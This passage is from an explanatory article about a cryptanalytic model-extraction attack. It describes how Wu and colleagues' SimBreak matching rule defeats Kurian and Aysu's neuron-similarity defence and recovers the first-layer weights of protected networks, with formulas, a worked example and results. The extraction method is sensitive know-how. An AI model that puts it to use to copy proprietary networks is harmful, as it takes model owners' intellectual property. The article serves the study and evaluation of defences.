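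A single false match can then merge two neurons, because the program treats each measurement as a point in a graph, connects any two that match, and takes each connected cluster as one neuron. For example, it may have five correctly matched measurements of one neuron and five of another. If one measurement from the first group happens to match one from the second, the program treats all ten as a single neuron, even though the other 24 pairs between the groups don't match.

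Wu and colleagues counted 83 false connections in the protected network with two layers of 8 neurons, 337 with layers of 16, 12,338 with layers of 32 and 50,074 with layers of 64. They found none in the ordinary versions of the same four networks. In each protected network, the program had merged every neuron of the first layer into one group.

Kurian and Aysu reported that the program found fewer groups than there were neurons, and that collecting more critical points and trying again did not help. They concluded that some neurons shared the same signature. Wu and colleagues later found that the signatures were different but the program was failing to distinguish them.

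More critical points can add connections to the graph but never remove them, so two merged neurons stay merged. The program was stuck and would probably have failed even after 48 days, so its failure in the 48-hour test doesn't show how long a working attack would take.

Even a penalty with λ at one billionth has this effect, perhaps because some weights have almost nothing else acting on them, though nobody has tested this explanation. The corners of the digit images are blank in every training example, so the weights for those pixels do not affect the prediction error. Ordinary training leaves them near their random starting values, but even a faint penalty could pull them together, especially with Adam, a common training method that enlarges very small adjustments. Ten such weights are enough for the old program to confuse one neuron with another.

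### Comparing every weight and the bias

Wu and colleagues named their replacement rule SimBreak. It compares two measurements, with weight vectors p and q, by looking for the single factor s that brings q as close as possible to p across all the entries that both contain. The least-squares solution is

s = (p · q) / (q · q).

The direction distance between them is what remains after this scaling, relative to the length of p:

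D = |p − s · q| / |p|.

D is the sine of the angle between the vectors, so it is zero when they point in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the signs at this stage.

Two different neurons can still have parallel weights, so SimBreak also compares the biases. The attacker calculates each bias from the critical point, where the neuron's value must be zero, and applies the same factor s:

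B = |b_p − s · b_q| / (|b_p| + |s · b_q|).

The program matches the two measurements only if both distances are below set limits.

A layer with six inputs shows the difference between the two rules. Neuron A has weights (1, 2, −1, 3, 2, −4) and bias 1. Neuron B has the same bias and first four weights, but its last two weights are 1 and −3. Neuron C has the same weights as A but a bias of 1.5. The attacker measures A twice and B and C once each, with a different unknown factor each time. The last three columns compare each measurement with the first.

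| Measurement | Weights | Bias | Agreeing entries | Direction distance | Bias distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first time | (2, 4, −2, 6, 4, −8) | 2 | | | |
| A, second time | (−0.5, −1, 0.5, −1.5, −1, 2) | −0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−1, −2, 1, −3, −1, 3) | −1 | 4 | 0.197 | 0.074 |
| C | (1, 2, −1, 3, 2, −4) | 1.5 | 6 | 0 | 0.2 |

With six inputs, the old rule requires four agreeing entries. Dividing A's first measurement by its first entry gives (1, 2, −1, 3, 2, −4), and doing the same for B gives (1, 2, −1, 3, 1, −3). The first four entries agree, so the old program merges A and B into one neuron. It also merges A and C, because it does not compare biases.

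SimBreak finds the best factor between A and B to be s = −58/25 = −2.32. Scaling B by this factor gives (2.32, 4.64, −2.32, 6.96, 2.32, −6.96), which fits no entry of A well. The distance of 0.197 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees. Repeated measurements of the same neuron in 64-bit arithmetic typically differ by far less, so the program can safely reject the match. For C, the directions agree perfectly with s = 2, but the biases are then 2 and 3, which gives a bias distance of |2 − 3| / (2 + 3) = 0.2. SimBreak accepts only the second measurement of A as a match.

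### What SimBreak recovered

Wu and colleagues attacked the same six protected networks, using Kurian and Aysu's published models. The attack recovered none of the first-layer signatures with the old rule and all of them with SimBreak, from 8 neurons in the smallest network to 64 in the largest. The largest relative error in any weight was 2^−22.27, or about two ten-millionths.

The attack needed about 27 critical points for the layer of 8 neurons and 200 for the layer of 64, or roughly three per neuron. The ordinary program also collects at least three per neuron before it stops, so the defence did not noticeably increase the number the attacker had to gather.

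Wu and colleagues stopped at the first-layer signatures and did not recover the signs, later layers or a complete copy of any network. The signs could be somewhat harder to find than usual, because similar neurons make the neuron wiggle less reliable. But all six first layers have far fewer neurons than their 784 inputs, so an attacker can normally change one neuron without affecting the others. For example, if two neurons have weights (3, −1) and (3.1, −1), a step of (1, 3.1) changes the first by −0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. That change is small for such a long step, but easily large enough to measure in a precise output.

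Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, what remains is an ordinary network. Published methods should be able to extract the rest of the four networks with two hidden layers. The network with eight hidden layers may be harder, since the program that Kurian and Aysu used could not finish extracting its deeper layers even without the defence. Liu and colleagues also found that measurements from deeper layers can match one another and look like a neuron of the layer being extracted. SimBreak's two tests might not detect this, because such measurements can agree in both direction and bias.

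Wu and colleagues also did not attack the networks trained on random data, where the penalty was strongest, so their result covers values of λ up to 10^−6. All their networks were small, with at most 64 neurons per hidden layer. The attacker knew the architecture, could submit any real numbers as input and saw the raw output. Kurian and Aysu had assumed the same kind of access, so the attack stays within the defence's threat model.

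Kurian and Aysu do not appear to have published a reply. In the 2025 press release, Aysu had described a "barrier of similarity" that left the attack unable to proceed, but predicted that people would eventually find a way around the defence. NC State's 2026 feature *Protecting the IP of AI Systems* repeated both statements.

### Whether stronger similarity would help

An owner could respond by raising λ until the neurons are too similar for SimBreak to separate. This would probably reduce accuracy, as Kurian and Aysu warn. A layer of nearly identical neurons passes on little more than one number about each image unless their biases differ. If they do, the layer can pass on more, but the attacker can use the biases to tell the neurons apart.

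Separating the neurons also matters less when they are very similar. Suppose the example network's weights were 3 and 3.000001 instead of 3 and 3.1. An attacker who mistook the two neurons for one would recover max(0, 9.000001x₁ − 3x₂). This differs from the true output only in the narrow region between the two critical lines, and for x₁ between 0 and 1 the error there is less than a millionth. Similarly, Wu and colleagues point out that when neurons have identical weights and biases, the attacker can use the one recovered signature for all of them. Where the grouping is unclear, the attacker can try several groupings, complete the extraction for each and keep the copy that matches the oracle. That would take more work, possibly much more if the grouping of many neurons were unclear.

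The exception is a pair of similar neurons with very large outgoing weights of opposite sign. If these weights were about a million and minus a million, a difference of a millionth in the incoming weights could change the output by as much as 1, and the attacker would have to separate the two neurons precisely. The similarity penalty does nothing to produce such pairs. If an owner built them deliberately, tiny rounding errors could spoil the network's predictions.

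Training neurons to be similar might protect a network better if its outputs are also rounded. Wu and colleagues excluded altered outputs from their tests, so their attacker could take steps short enough to isolate each neuron. Rounding forces an attacker to take longer steps, and joint switching became more common as steps grew. In the widest network, it occurred in none of the 301,632 probes at a step of 10^−4 but in 10,385 at 10^−3, and attacks on rounded outputs often use steps hundreds of times longer than that. No published experiment has combined the two defences. Kurian and Aysu's threat model also includes oracles that return only labels, but the attack they ran used raw outputs, so it is unknown how similar neurons would affect a label-only attack.
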